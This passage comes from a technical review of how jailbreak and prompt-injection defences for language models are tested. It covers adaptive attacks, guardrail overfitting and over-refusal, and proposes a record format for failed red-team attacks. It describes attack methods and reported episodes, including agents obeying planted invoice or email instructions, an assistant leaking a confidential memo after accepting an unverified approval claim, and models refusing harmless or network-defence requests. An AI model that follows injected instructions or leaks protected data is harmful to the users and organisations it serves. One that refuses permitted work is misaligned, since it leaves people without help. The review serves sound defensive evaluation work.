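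Biroli (2026) examined repeated sampling in more detail in *Escaping Alignment*. The main experiments used 400 harmful requests and small open-weight models. For each request, Biroli made 100 randomly altered versions and sampled 300 answers to each. A separate run used 10,000 altered versions with one answer to each.

A simple count of refusals treats every answer as independent, but answers to the same altered version share whatever makes that version strong or weak. 300 answers to one version therefore provide less information than one answer to each of 300 versions. By Biroli's formula, the returns from extra answers per version start to diminish after about eight for Qwen2.5-7B. In the extreme case where each version either always works or never does, a tester who draws 100 answers to each of three versions and sees 300 refusals has run only three independent trials. The upper bound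 on the attack's success rate is then 63% instead of 1%.

Biroli also disputes the curve that Feng and colleagues use, which implies that the share of unbroken requests eventually falls at a steady rate (a power law). In Biroli's data, the rate kept changing. Biroli's own statistical model, fitted to the first 100 versions and tested on up to 10,000, was typically off by a factor of about 1.2 in the share of requests still unbroken. The earlier curve was off by a factor of about 1.7 for one language model and 1.9 for another. After enough attempts, only the hardest request is left, and the curve then describes that request and reveals little about the language model's behaviour on others.

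These results come from models with three to nine billion parameters, and mostly from random noise added inside the model, which users of a commercial service can't add. The judges also disagreed, with one flagging 4.4% of a set of responses as harmful and another flagging 0.3%. Biroli's model excludes attackers who revise their attempts after failures.

*Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, treats an adaptive attacker's whole sequence of attempts as one trial with a fixed budget. This is sensible because the attempts build on each other. If an attacker gets 150 queries in each of 100 scenarios, the test has 100 trials.

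### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Better statistics can't help if the test attacks are much weaker than the real ones. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence they chose the kind of adaptive attack they thought most likely to work. Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time:

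| Type of defence | Result under automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model (3 defences) | Attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time |
| Training on examples of attacks (3) | Attacks succeeded 96% to 100% of the time |
| Separate filters (4) | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Checks that rely on a secret the attacker doesn't know (2) | One bypassed in every case; 76% for MELON, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

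The tests differed between defences, so the table can't be used to rank them. Attack success rates also depend on the model behind the defence. With GPT-5 Mini, the automated attacks succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time, depending on the defence.

GPT-5 Mini's results also show that a clean record can be misleading. With no defence added to the model, a standard static attack failed in all 80 test cases. If those cases are treated as independent trials, the upper bound on the static attack's success rate is 3.7%. That bound was calculated correctly, but it didn't apply to the adaptive attack, which succeeded in 75% of cases.

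More than 500 people also took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. Participants collectively broke all 29 scenarios on which the researchers could compare them with the automated search, which broke 69%. Yet most individual submissions failed, and only 0.4% succeeded when MELON protected Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on. A developer could truthfully publish that figure even though people had broken every scenario. Inexperienced participants may have made most of the submissions, which would lower the success rate per submission.

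*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) attributes these results to attackers with access to the model's internals or to a filter's decisions. That is a fair concern for some of the automated tests, in which the attacker received the filter's confidence score. It doesn't explain the contest results, because participants could see the agent's reasoning and actions but nobody told them that a defence might be present.

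The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested exclude systems in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted material. They left these out because attacks on them were guaranteed to fail in most of the test scenarios, though they point out that such systems suit only some tasks. The study is therefore strong evidence that low attack success rates against static attacks are unreliable, but much weaker evidence that no defence can work.

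### The precedent in image classification

Researchers working on image classifiers had already met this problem. In the early 2010s they discovered adversarial examples, inputs altered so that a classifier mislabels them. Many teams published defences, and others regularly broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. Nasr and colleagues cite 2017 work in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting such images. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner wrote that a whole group of defences gave "a false sense of security". *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) credits Tramèr and colleagues with establishing the later standard of testing a defence against an attacker who knows it and adapts to it.

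Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers forgot this when they turned to language models, and that testing is now worse than it was for images a decade ago. The comparison is useful, but language models are harder to test in two ways. Standard algorithms that need little computation break image defences more reliably than people can, so a defence that survives them has passed a demanding test. Automated attacks on language models are less dependable, and skilled people often do better, so surviving the automated attacks proves less. It is also clear whether an image attack has succeeded, because the classifier either gives the wrong label or doesn't, while a test of a language model usually needs a judge to decide whether the attack worked.

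The image research did produce some lasting defences. Generating new attacks throughout training made models meaningfully more robust, but only against the kinds of attack used.

### Retests in 2026

Later tests suggest that some models have become much harder to attack, though the results still depend heavily on the attacker. *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests. Static attacks that disguised the text almost always failed, but the strongest adaptive search broke Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of the requests, or about 900. That is far below the success rates against the 12 defences, although the tests are too different to compare directly.

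*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested several existing defences, including three of the 12 that Nasr and colleagues tested. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the highest attack success rate, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. These gaps are smaller than those Nasr and colleagues found, but the ranking of defences under static attacks still can't be trusted, because adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against the defences that ranked best.

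The best evidence on attacker skill comes from *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind paper by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026). They built 100 scenarios in which an injection is meant to make an agent call a tool unrelated to its user's task. Sixteen attacking agents worked on each scenario and shared notes. Together they could test up to 320 injections.

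Gemini 4 Argon resisted Gemini 3.7 Flash's attacks in all 100 scenarios for the first 150 queries. A tester who stopped there would have had as many as 15,000 failed queries and no successes. If each scenario counts as one trial, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 3%. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked another copy of itself, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34 with the full budget. With the full budget, the same attacker failed in only 10 of the 100 scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash and in only one against Kimi K3.

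Kurakin and colleagues had the attackers aim for random, harmless actions, such as logging someone's blood pressure during a tutoring task, so that the model couldn't resist just by recognising that an action was dangerous. A model might do better against a plainly malicious instruction. The researchers also switched off the defences that normally surround Gemini, so the figures measure one layer of protection and can't show how often the complete product would fail.

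The results support the position in Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* that weak attacks reveal little about how susceptible a system is. They also mean that a good result can become outdated, even if the defended model hasn't changed, when someone releases a better attacker.

In one retest, Narisetty and colleagues found that a defence called Progent held up. Progent uses rules outside the model to control the tools an agent can call. On an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An adaptive attack, written to get around the rules, succeeded only 2.6% of the time. Progent's developers had found similarly low rates with their own adaptive attacks.

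Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds security tools on this kind of design, are cautious about the result. They tried one attack template on a weak agent, using eight user tasks from each of three sets. They suspect that the changes meant to evade the defence also made the injection less persuasive to the agent, which would explain why the adaptive attack did worse than the ordinary one. The defence also reduced the share of user tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

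In one of the three sets, no attack succeeded even with Progent switched off, apparently because many of the tasks only required the agent to read and summarise. As in the *Prismata* test described earlier, those failed attacks are not evidence of how well the defence works.

### Refusals under a stated budget

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how much work it takes. They would not count a defence as secure if a cluster of graphics processors could overcome it in a day. A developer may reasonably reply that few of the people who misuse a customer-service chatbot have such a cluster, and that a defence can be worth having if it stops most of them. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues, described earlier, rests on similar reasoning. Nasr and colleagues also accept that filters are useful against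 unsophisticated attacks.

The reply is sound, but it doesn't justify most of the 12 defences. In the automated prompt-injection tests, the median number of queries a successful attack needed ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. An ordinary user could send that many messages in an afternoon, though finding the right ones would take skill or a capable attacking model. A developer who argues that attackers are limited therefore has to state the limit and test the defence up to it.

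Gemini 4 Argon, for example, resisted in 66 of 100 scenarios against an attacker that was as capable as the model itself, could make up to 320 queries and couldn't see its reasoning. If those scenarios are a fair sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 75%. This result is useful to a developer whose attackers fit that description, but it doesn't cover an attacker who has 3,000 queries or can read the model's reasoning. In another test by Kurakin and colleagues, resistance to a weaker attacker fell from 100% to 92% when the reasoning was visible.

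After a refusal, an attacker may still succeed with what remains of the stated budget, so the tester can count a trial as one the defence survived only if the whole budget runs out without a success. Enough of these trials give an upper bound on how often that kind of attacker succeeds within that budget. To extend the bound to a larger budget or a more capable attacker, the tester needs another reason to expect the defence to hold, such as good evidence about why the model refused.

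## Do defences overfit to the attacks that were observed?

A good test result means less if the developers built the defence from the same attacks they tested it on, because the defence may still fail against new ones. Machine-learning researchers call this problem overfitting, which happens when a system learns its particular training examples instead of the general rule behind them.

For a defence, overfitting can be measured as the difference between two success rates:

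overfitting gap = ASR on unseen attack families − ASR on seen attack families

A family is "seen" if the developers used attacks from it to train or adjust the defence. If attacks succeed 3% of the time in seen families and 28% in unseen ones, the gap is 25 percentage points.

Some families are simply stronger than others, though, and that can produce a gap too. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, the attack families that the researchers started training with succeeded against an undefended agent 6% to 17% of the time. The families they saved for testing succeeded 25% to 46% of the time. To allow for this, testers can calculate the share of attacks that the defence stopped:

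share stopped = 1 − (ASR with the defence ÷ ASR without it)

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of jailbreak research, call this the defence success rate. An invented example shows why it helps:

| | ASR, seen families | ASR, unseen families | Share stopped, seen and unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 15% | 35% | |
| Defence A | 3% | 7% | 80% and 80% |
| Defence B | 3% | 28% | 80% and 20% |

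Defence A has a gap of four points only because the unseen attacks were stronger. Defence B has overfitted.

### Four routes to overfitting

1. **Leaked prompts.** The training data includes the test prompts, perhaps because someone published them years earlier.
2. **Narrow coverage.** The developers train on many attacks that all work in much the same way.
3. **Learning the wrapper.** The model learns to react to the text around a harmful request and pays little attention to the request.
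4. **Selection.** The developers compare several defences on one benchmark and keep the winner, which may merely suit that benchmark.

Each route to overfitting needs a different check. Testers can detect a leak by putting new prompts in old wrappers, but they need new attack families to detect narrow coverage. To find out whether a model has learned the wrapper, they need to put harmless requests in the same wrappers, as in the earlier payload-and-wrapper design. To check for overfitting through selection, they need a second benchmark that was not used to make the selection.

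### Filters on public and new prompts

The largest reported drop comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025), which tested ten guardrail models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Guardrail models are language models trained to label requests as safe or unsafe. The public prompts included jailbreaks that people had shared in 2022 and 2023, so the models' developers could easily have trained on them. Most of the new prompts placed a request in a professional setting, such as academic research or corporate security.

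Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but it scored 91.0% on the public prompts and only 33.8% on the new ones. Young considers this consistent with severe overfitting and possibly with leaked prompts, but accepts that the study can't prove a leak.

Unfortunately, the two sets contained very different shares of harmless prompts: about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts, but only ten of the 145 new ones. A filter that passed everything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a drop of 32 points. Young's other figures make it possible to estimate the results for harmful prompts alone. The ranges below allow for any result on the ten harmless new prompts:

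| Filter | Reported drop in accuracy | Harmful public prompts missed | Harmful new prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57 points | 9–10% | 64–71% |
| WildGuard-7B | 46 points | 15–16% | 56–63% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 38 points | 17–18% | 50–57% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26 points | 78–79% | 73–81% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 7 points | 49–51% | 47–54% |

The three most accurate filters still did far worse on the new prompts. Llama Guard's drop nearly disappears, but it missed almost four-fifths of the harmful prompts in both sets, so a small drop doesn't show that a filter works well. Young calls Granite Guardian 3.2 5B the best at generalising, but it missed about half of both sets, sometimes because it answered the request instead of classifying it.

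The new prompts were also harder for reasons other than novelty. Young wrote them to get past filters, and some are hard to call harmful. One published example is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which a filter could reasonably allow. To separate novelty from difficulty, a researcher could put the public requests into the new professional settings and the new requests into the old jailbreak templates.

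Young also tried seven formats for the instructions given to the filters. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point, which Young takes as a sign that it understands what makes a request harmful. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with Qwen3Guard's drop on new prompts, which was the largest. A filter can evidently handle changes of format and still fail on unfamiliar attacks.

### Have newer models memorised the benchmark?

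The best evidence against leaked prompts as a general explanation comes from the May 2026 review. Xu and colleagues used HarmBench, a set of harmful requests published in early 2024, to compare two weaker models (Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) with two more robust ones (o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The paper calls these pairs "older" and "newer", though all four are now old. The team then assembled new requests, filtered out any that resembled HarmBench's, and repeated the same 13 jailbreak methods. The average success rates were:

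| | HarmBench requests | New requests |
|---|---|---|
| "Older" models | 60.0% | 58.7% |
| "Newer" models | 19.8% | 22.8% |
| Difference | 40.2 points | 36.0 points |

The newer models' advantage shrank by about four points on the new requests. A second table in the paper gives different results for some of the same tests, and those figures put the remaining advantage at about 32 points. On either set of figures, the newer models kept most of their lead, which would be unlikely if they had only memorised HarmBench.

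The team also tried to create the advantage artificially by training the two older models on HarmBench. According to the paper, this cut the average attack success rate by 27.9 points on HarmBench and 26.1 on the new requests. At least one of those averages is probably wrong, because the same column of 13 results appears under two headings. In the unaffected columns, the rate fell 20 points for Qwen on HarmBench and 18 points for Mistral on the new requests. So training on the benchmark helped, and at least some of the benefit carried over to new requests.

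This is good evidence that the two newer models hadn't simply learned a list of forbidden requests, but it doesn't show how they would handle unseen attack families, since the jailbreak methods were the same throughout. The result also doesn't hold for every recent model. Attacks on DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B succeeded about 62% of the time on HarmBench, roughly as often as on the older pair.

### Training on too few kinds of attack

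Developers can automatically generate thousands of training attacks that cover only a small range of methods. An automated attacker rewarded only for success tends to find one approach that works and repeat it with small changes. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports this pattern in the training of an agent built on Qwen3-4B. The training data combined standard injections with ones from such an attacker, and the generated injections clustered around two known templates. After training, attacks from InjecAgent, a family absent from the training data, succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%.

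The paper presents this as a failure to generalise, but the evidence is mixed. The increase is 21 cases out of 420, which could be chance, and the average attack success rate across five test families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. That average is also doubtful, because two of the five families were the templates that the attacker kept returning to, so the agent had in effect trained on part of its test. Most of the improvement may have come from those two.

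To make the attacker more varied, the team added a reward for new strategies. One language model describes how each attack works, and an algorithm breaks these descriptions down into a small set of reusable components. Another model then scores, from 1 to 5, how fully the known components explain a new attack:

diversity reward = 1 − (score − 1) ÷ 4

An attack scores 5 and earns no reward if the known components explain it completely, and scores 1 and earns the full reward if they don't explain it at all.

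The first test of this reward was inconclusive. The researchers divided each training run into phases and trained a fresh copy of the agent on the attacks from each phase. With the reward, success on an unseen family fell from 50% in the first phase to 20% in the last. Without it, success rose from 20% to 25%. Because the two runs started 30 points apart, the five-point difference at the end means little.

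A later comparison is more convincing. It used 40 test cases and an attacker that searched for injections effective against the trained agent. The attacker succeeded in 20 cases when the agent had trained only on standard attacks, and in seven when it had trained on the more varied ones. It succeeded in three against the finished defence, RETA, which also teaches the agent to check each action against the user's task. RETA also cut the success rate of static injections on other benchmarks, from 58.6% to 9.1% on one and from 55.4% to 0.1% on another.

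Variety seems to help filters too. In *DARWIN* (July 2026), Qi, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3Guard-8B, the filter with the largest drop in Young's study, against an attacker whose list of strategies grew from 50 to 200. For the final test, they held out entire attack families from both the attacker's list and the filter's training. They defined these families by how the attacks work, not by their wording. They combined 30 strategies from the held-out families with 100 harmful requests and kept only the attacks that preserved the original intent.

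| Filter | Unseen attacks that got through |
|---|---|
| When the attacker had 50 strategies | 54% |
| After further training against a fixed list of 50 | 49% |
| After training against a growing list that ignored feedback from the filter | 38% |
| After the full method, with 200 strategies | 26% |

More training on the same 50 strategies barely helped, so much of the improvement probably came from the new strategies. But one unseen attack in four still got through, and these were static attacks that made no use of the filter's responses. The attacks were also unseen only in the training that Qi and colleagues did. Qwen3Guard's original developers may already have trained it on some of those families.

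The drop from 54% to 26% is an improvement on unseen attacks, but it doesn't show whether the filter overfits less. To determine that, we would also need the attack success rate for seen families under the same conditions. If that rate also fell by 28 points, the gap between seen and unseen families would be unchanged.

### A defence trained on 30 examples

Developers may not always need broad coverage. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) trained a defence on only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. The method selects about a fifth of a language model's attention heads, the parts that carry information between tokens, and learns to strengthen or weaken their output depending on the prompt. The model's own weights stay the same.

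The harmful examples came from three sources: plain requests, hand-written jailbreaks, and GCG, an attack that uses a model's internals to search for a string of text that gets past its safeguards. The team then tested five models on new prompts from these sources and on six other attacks. Averages calculated from the published results show no sign of overfitting:

| | ASR, three seen types | ASR, six unseen types |
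|---|---|---|
| No defence | 28% | 29% |
| AttentionSwitch | 5% | 3% |

The overfitting gap is about −2 points. However, five of the six unseen attacks closely resemble GCG, because they also search for strings using a model's internals. The sixth, PAIR, is a fairer test, because it uses a second language model to keep rewriting the request. On OpenChat-3.5, the defence cut PAIR's success rate from 70% to 18% and GCG's from 65% to 5%, so it did generalise, though not perfectly. Training on a family of attacks evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to it, since hand-written jailbreaks still worked on OpenChat 26% of the time even though the training had included some.

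In another experiment, Obidov and colleagues trained the defence on 15 plain harmful requests and 15 harmless ones, with no jailbreaks. They then ran adaptive versions of GCG and PAIR against each defended model. The models rejected 85% of attacks on average, up from 59% without the defence. This gain can't come from overfitting to jailbreak wrappers, because the training data contained none. The benefit varied by model, and on DeepSeek-7B adaptive GCG still succeeded 29% of the time, down from 42%.

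The models in these tests had between 7 billion and 27 billion parameters, and the same approach might not suit a larger model that already refuses nearly all plain harmful requests. But the results suggest that developers don't need to collect examples of every kind of attack. Some models may already be able to recognise harm, and a little training may be enough to make them act on that ability more often.

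### Choosing the winner

Selection can produce the same illusion without any training. Suppose ten defences each let through 10% of attacks, and a developer tests each one on 100 attacks. By luck, the best of the ten will typically let through only about 6%. In a fresh test, it would probably let through about 10%.

A benchmark can also favour defences that happen to suit its attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* includes a comparison of several defences on Qwen3-4B, with these average success rates:

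| Defence | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| PIGuard, a filter | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| MetaSecAlign, trained on examples of attacks | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| MELON, a hidden check on the agent's behaviour | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| Sandwiching, reminders around untrusted text | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% |

The researchers chose the 40 cases for the adaptive test because they were vulnerable, so each defence is best compared with the undefended agent in the same column. PIGuard stopped nine-tenths of the static attacks and none of the adaptive ones. Choosing the existing defence with the lowest static attack success rate would therefore have meant choosing the one with the highest adaptive rate in the whole comparison. The same was true on Llama 3.1 8B. Sandwiching stopped about half of the attacks in both tests, which was a mediocre result in the static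 one. The adaptive figures are averages over six attackers, and the most effective attacker succeeded more often.

Overfitting in the sense used here does not account for all of the difference between the columns. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so it may beat a defence through persistence, without finding a new kind of attack. RETA's results also need independent confirmation, because its developers ran the tests and one of their six adaptive attackers closely resembles the one they used in training.

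### Over-refusal as a symptom

A defence that refuses everything has an overfitting gap of zero. Obidov and colleagues came close to producing one when they applied ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's own weights, to the same 30 examples. Across the five models, the fine-tuned versions rejected 96% of attacks, almost as many as AttentionSwitch, so anyone testing only harmful requests would have concluded that the defence generalised very well. But the fine-tuned versions gave helpful answers to only 25% of ordinary instructions, and the Llama model to only 4%.

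Milder over-refusal can be a sign that a model has learned the wrong cue. The team also tested ASGuard, a defence that adjusts attention heads in a different way. On OpenChat, increasing the training examples from 30 to 120 raised the share of attacks rejected from 75% to 98%. It also raised refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding questions from 15% to 36%, compared with 4% for the undefended model. At least part of the apparent gain in robustness probably came from the model refusing anything suspicious more readily.

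Qi and colleagues tried to prevent this by putting harmless requests into jailbreak wrappers during training, so that the filter couldn't treat the wrapper as proof of harm. They also used nine harmless prompts for every harmful one. On a test set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the filter passed 80%. It passed 59% when they stopped disguising the harmless training prompts, and 25% when they left out harmless prompts. The filter caught more harmful prompts in both cases, so someone who measured only detection would have preferred the versions that blocked more harmless requests.

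The researchers think the filter learns to detect intent from disguised harmless prompts. That may be right, but the test requests were undisguised. A filter that had only learned to block disguised requests should still have let these through, so the lower figures suggest a broader tendency to block. Harmless requests in unfamiliar disguises would test the explanation more directly.

Agents can develop a similar problem. In some of RETA's failures, the agent became so wary of outside data that it ignored details it needed and abandoned the user's task. The log would record a failed attack, but the user got no help. In other failures, the agent recognised the injection and carried it out anyway. Training on more varied attacks might not fix that, since the agent had already identified the threat.

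Models that have learned poor cues for refusal are especially likely to wrongly refuse people who defend computer networks, because these people's requests use the vocabulary of attacks. In the competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, models refused requests from some of the students doing this work. Developers should therefore include defenders' requests when they test whether a model recognises malicious intent or only the words that often accompany it.

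Over-refusal can come from overfitting or from a developer's choice to be cautious, as when Anthropic widened the safety margin for Fable 5. The pattern of refusals can help tell the two apart. If new refusals fall mostly on harmless requests that share wording or formatting with the training attacks, the model has probably learned to refuse based on those features. Refusals spread across a whole subject may instead mean that the developer set a stricter threshold.

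### How a catalogue of refusals could make things worse

Developers who catalogue failed attacks will be tempted to train on them. Nobody seems to have tested the effect of such training directly, but evidence on other defences suggests several ways it could go wrong.

A catalogue reflects the attacks that testers tried. In the earlier example of 1,000 attempts, 760 of the 950 failed attacks used role-play. A developer who trained on all 950 would devote four-fifths of the training to a single technique. Sampling equally from each family would help if the developer had grouped the attacks by how they work.

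The model also refuses most of these attacks already, so further training may strengthen whatever led it to refuse. If it refused a phishing request because of the word "password", rewarding that refusal could make it rely on the word even more. Developers need to check the cause of a refusal before using it as a good example. They should also pair the refused request with a harmless one that shares its suspicious features, such as a request for a genuine notice about resetting passwords.

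Publishing a catalogue of attacks creates another problem, because other companies may train on it, either deliberately or because it turns up in text they collect from the web. A later model could then score well on those attacks only because it had seen them in training. The catalogue would still be a useful record of past attacks, but it would no longer be a useful test.

The catalogue's categories could also narrow the next round of testing. Testers may look for more examples of the 12 categories and overlook an attack that fits none of them. A team could reduce this risk by having some testers work without seeing the catalogue.

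Developers can still learn from refusals by using the catalogue to decide what to test, without adding its entries to the training data. For instance, if the catalogue suggests that a model reacts to a certain wrapper, they can try the same harmful requests without the wrapper and see whether the model still refuses.

### Tests that use unseen attacks

Developers can guard against overfitting by setting some attacks aside before anyone uses the catalogue to change the defence. They should hold out whole families, because a random split would put near-copies of the same attack in both the training and test data. Names are a poor guide to families, as the five relatives of GCG show. Developers also need to screen any attacks they generate later, because an automated attacker may rediscover a reserved family. They can then repeat the test with a different family held out each time, as in the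 study of jailbreak probes described earlier.

The number of attack families matters more than the number of prompts. Suppose a defence faces 1,000 attacks from each of three unseen families, and the attacks succeed 2%, 5% and 35% of the time. The average is 14%, which looks precise because it comes from 3,000 attempts. But if the three are a random sample of the families attackers might use, the usual 95% confidence interval for the average runs from zero to about 59%. More prompts from the same three families would hardly narrow it.

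A **split by date** comes closest to the conditions a defence will face after release. The developer freezes the defence on a certain date and tests it only on attacks published later. Later attacks aren't always new in kind, since new jailbreaks often reuse and recombine older strategies. Attackers' tools also improve over time, so a rising success rate may not be due to overfitting. Running the later attacks on an undefended model as well would show how much stronger they are.

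Private prompts protect against leaks, but if they use familiar wrappers, they can't show whether a defence works only against familiar attacks. The set also has to be large enough to keep the margin of error small. With 145 prompts, Young's was about eight percentage points. The private and public sets should contain the same proportion of harmless prompts, so that a difference in accuracy doesn't just reflect the mix. Testers who send the prompts to a company's servers should either get the company to agree not to train on them or replace them after one use. Someone outside the team should check a sample of the labels, because other researchers can't inspect a private set.

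A developer could use these methods to find out whether training on a catalogue is worthwhile. The developer would train two copies of a defence with the same amount of data, one with examples from the catalogue and one with plain harmful and harmless requests, and then test both on the held-out families and on harmless requests in the same wrappers. If the catalogue improved results only on attacks it already contained, the developer should stop using it as training data and keep it for diagnosing failures.

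## What should a red team record and publish about failed attacks?

A catalogue of failed attacks can help developers diagnose a defence only if each entry records more than the fact that the attack failed. Official guidance offers little help, because most of it concerns other kinds of test. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which it said it expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation later. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), produced by public bodies from nine countries and the European Union, explicitly excludes red-teaming and tests of safeguards.

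The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* comes closer. It asks developers to state what their safeguards must prevent, describe them, document evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether this is enough. The institute also offers a template of questions. But the steps concern the safeguards as a whole, so a developer could follow them without explaining any particular failed attack. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, says there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological risks are effective.

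### Recording whole episodes

Testers first have to decide what counts as one attack. In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested four automated red-teaming services, which generate attacks and send them to an agent. They used 46 scenarios in ten open-source applications and counted three runs of each service in each scenario, 552 in total. Separate software checked the evidence from each run and confirmed that the attacker had achieved the goal in 21.0% to 25.4% of runs, depending on the service.

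The researchers also describe three episodes in detail, all using a service called Promptfoo. In one, Promptfoo posed as a colleague and asked a coding agent for a secret key. None of the agent's ten replies contained the key, so the attack failed. But the agent revealed some identifying details of the key, and it ran a diagnostic test whose result gave the attacker a more believable excuse for asking again.

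In another episode, an ordinary employee asked a workplace assistant for a confidential memo that a second agent held. The assistant refused because only management could see the memo. By the fourth message it had accepted an unverified claim of approval, and it failed to get the memo only because it couldn't find the second agent. After the fifth message it obtained the protected details and posted them in a group chat. If the test had stopped after four messages, the log would have recorded a failed attack that began with a sensible refusal, even though the assistant was no longer trying to protect the memo.

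In the third episode, a banking assistant read an invoice containing a planted instruction. It chose the attacker as the payee and asked the user to confirm the payment, as its system prompt required. The test included no user reply, so the run ended there. Zhou and colleagues count this as a failed attack, which is reasonable because no money moved. But with a real customer, the outcome would have depended on how carefully they read the request.

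The counted runs show why it is risky to rely on any one episode. Promptfoo failed in all three counted runs of the memo scenario, so the successful episode must have come from a separate run, possibly with different settings. In the secret-key scenario, Promptfoo succeeded in two of the three counted runs, although it failed in the described episode.

### A record for each failed attack

The record below is a synthesis of existing guidance and the experiments described in earlier sections. It is a proposal, not an existing standard.

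| Field | What to enter | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The outcome the attacker wanted, and what evidence would prove it | Without this, testers can't agree on what failed |
| Attack family | How the attack works, in general terms | Shows which kinds of attack the result covers |
| Attempts and budget | Number of tries, messages per try, hours, and the attacker's skill and access | A defence that survived one try may not survive 100 |
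| Version and settings | Model, provider, system prompt, tools and active safeguards | A change to any of these can change the result |
| Payload | Whether it reached the model, and whether the model understood it | Separates refusals from many incidental failures |
| Furthest progress | The last step towards the goal that the system completed | Identifies near-misses |
| Stopped by | The model, a filter, a permission, a person, a time limit, or unknown | Shows what the developer must not remove |
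| Stated reason | The model's explanation, or "none" | Suggests what to test |
| Tested cause | What the testers changed and what happened, or "unknown" | Supports predictions about other attacks |
| Confidence | High, medium or low, and why | Stops a guess from passing as a finding |
| Result on retest | Date, version and outcome | Shows whether the result still holds |

The red team's budget matters even when every attack fails, because a safety case like the one from Clymer and colleagues also counts the hours spent on failed attempts.

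The International Network recommends keeping full logs of the model and the judge, along with the model version, the provider and whether safeguards were on. Different providers may run the same model in ways that change its abilities, and its answers can vary even at settings meant to remove randomness. Full logs also help testers find clues they unknowingly left that the model was being tested. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent test called AgentHarm in which error messages displayed a folder named "benchmark". Researchers discovered only later that the model could have inferred from this that it was being tested.

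The "stopped by" field is easier to fill in if the team runs the attack with and without the extra safeguards. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should publish both sets of results so that policymakers can use them.

The confidence field is probably the easiest to abuse. One workable rule is to enter "high" only if the team used its proposed cause to predict the model's responses to new prompts and the predictions were correct. Confidence would be "medium" if the explanation is based on a single controlled comparison, and "low" if it is based on reading the log.

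### Two entries from an invented test

Suppose an agent summarises a company's incoming email and can also send files. An attacker plants an instruction in one message, hoping the agent will send the customer list to an outside address. The red team tries two versions:

| Field | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Send out the customer list; the mail server's log would prove it | The same |
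| Attack family | Prompt injection with a false claim of authority | Prompt injection disguised as part of the user's task |
| Attempts and budget | 20 runs, one injection in each; two hours; experienced tester | 20 runs, one injection in each; three hours; same tester |
| Version and settings | Version 1, default settings, mail filter on | The same |
| Payload | Reached the model and understood in all 20 runs | Reached the model in all 20 runs; understanding uncertain |
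| Furthest progress | Found the list but didn't attach it | None |
| Stopped by | The model | Unknown; the filter took no action |
| Stated reason | The sender had no authority | None |
| Tested cause | The outside address. With a company address, the agent sent the list in 12 of 20 runs | Unknown. New wording and a company address made no difference |
| Confidence | Medium | High that the filter didn't act; no view on the cause |
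| Result on retest | Version 2: no successes in 20 runs | Version 2: three successes in 20 runs |

In Attack 1, the agent's explanation sounds right, but the sender had no more authority when using a company address. The agent was mainly reacting to the address, so an attacker who had taken over an employee's account might have succeeded.

The team should record the cause of Attack 2's failure as "unknown", even if it is tempted to offer an explanation. The agent finished its summary without mentioning the planted instruction. It may have recognised an injection, or it may have passed over the text as irrelevant. The agent sent the same file when the user asked for it directly, which rules out inability, but none of the tests identified the cause. The team should still list what it tried so that the next tester doesn't have to repeat it.

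### Choosing which failures to read

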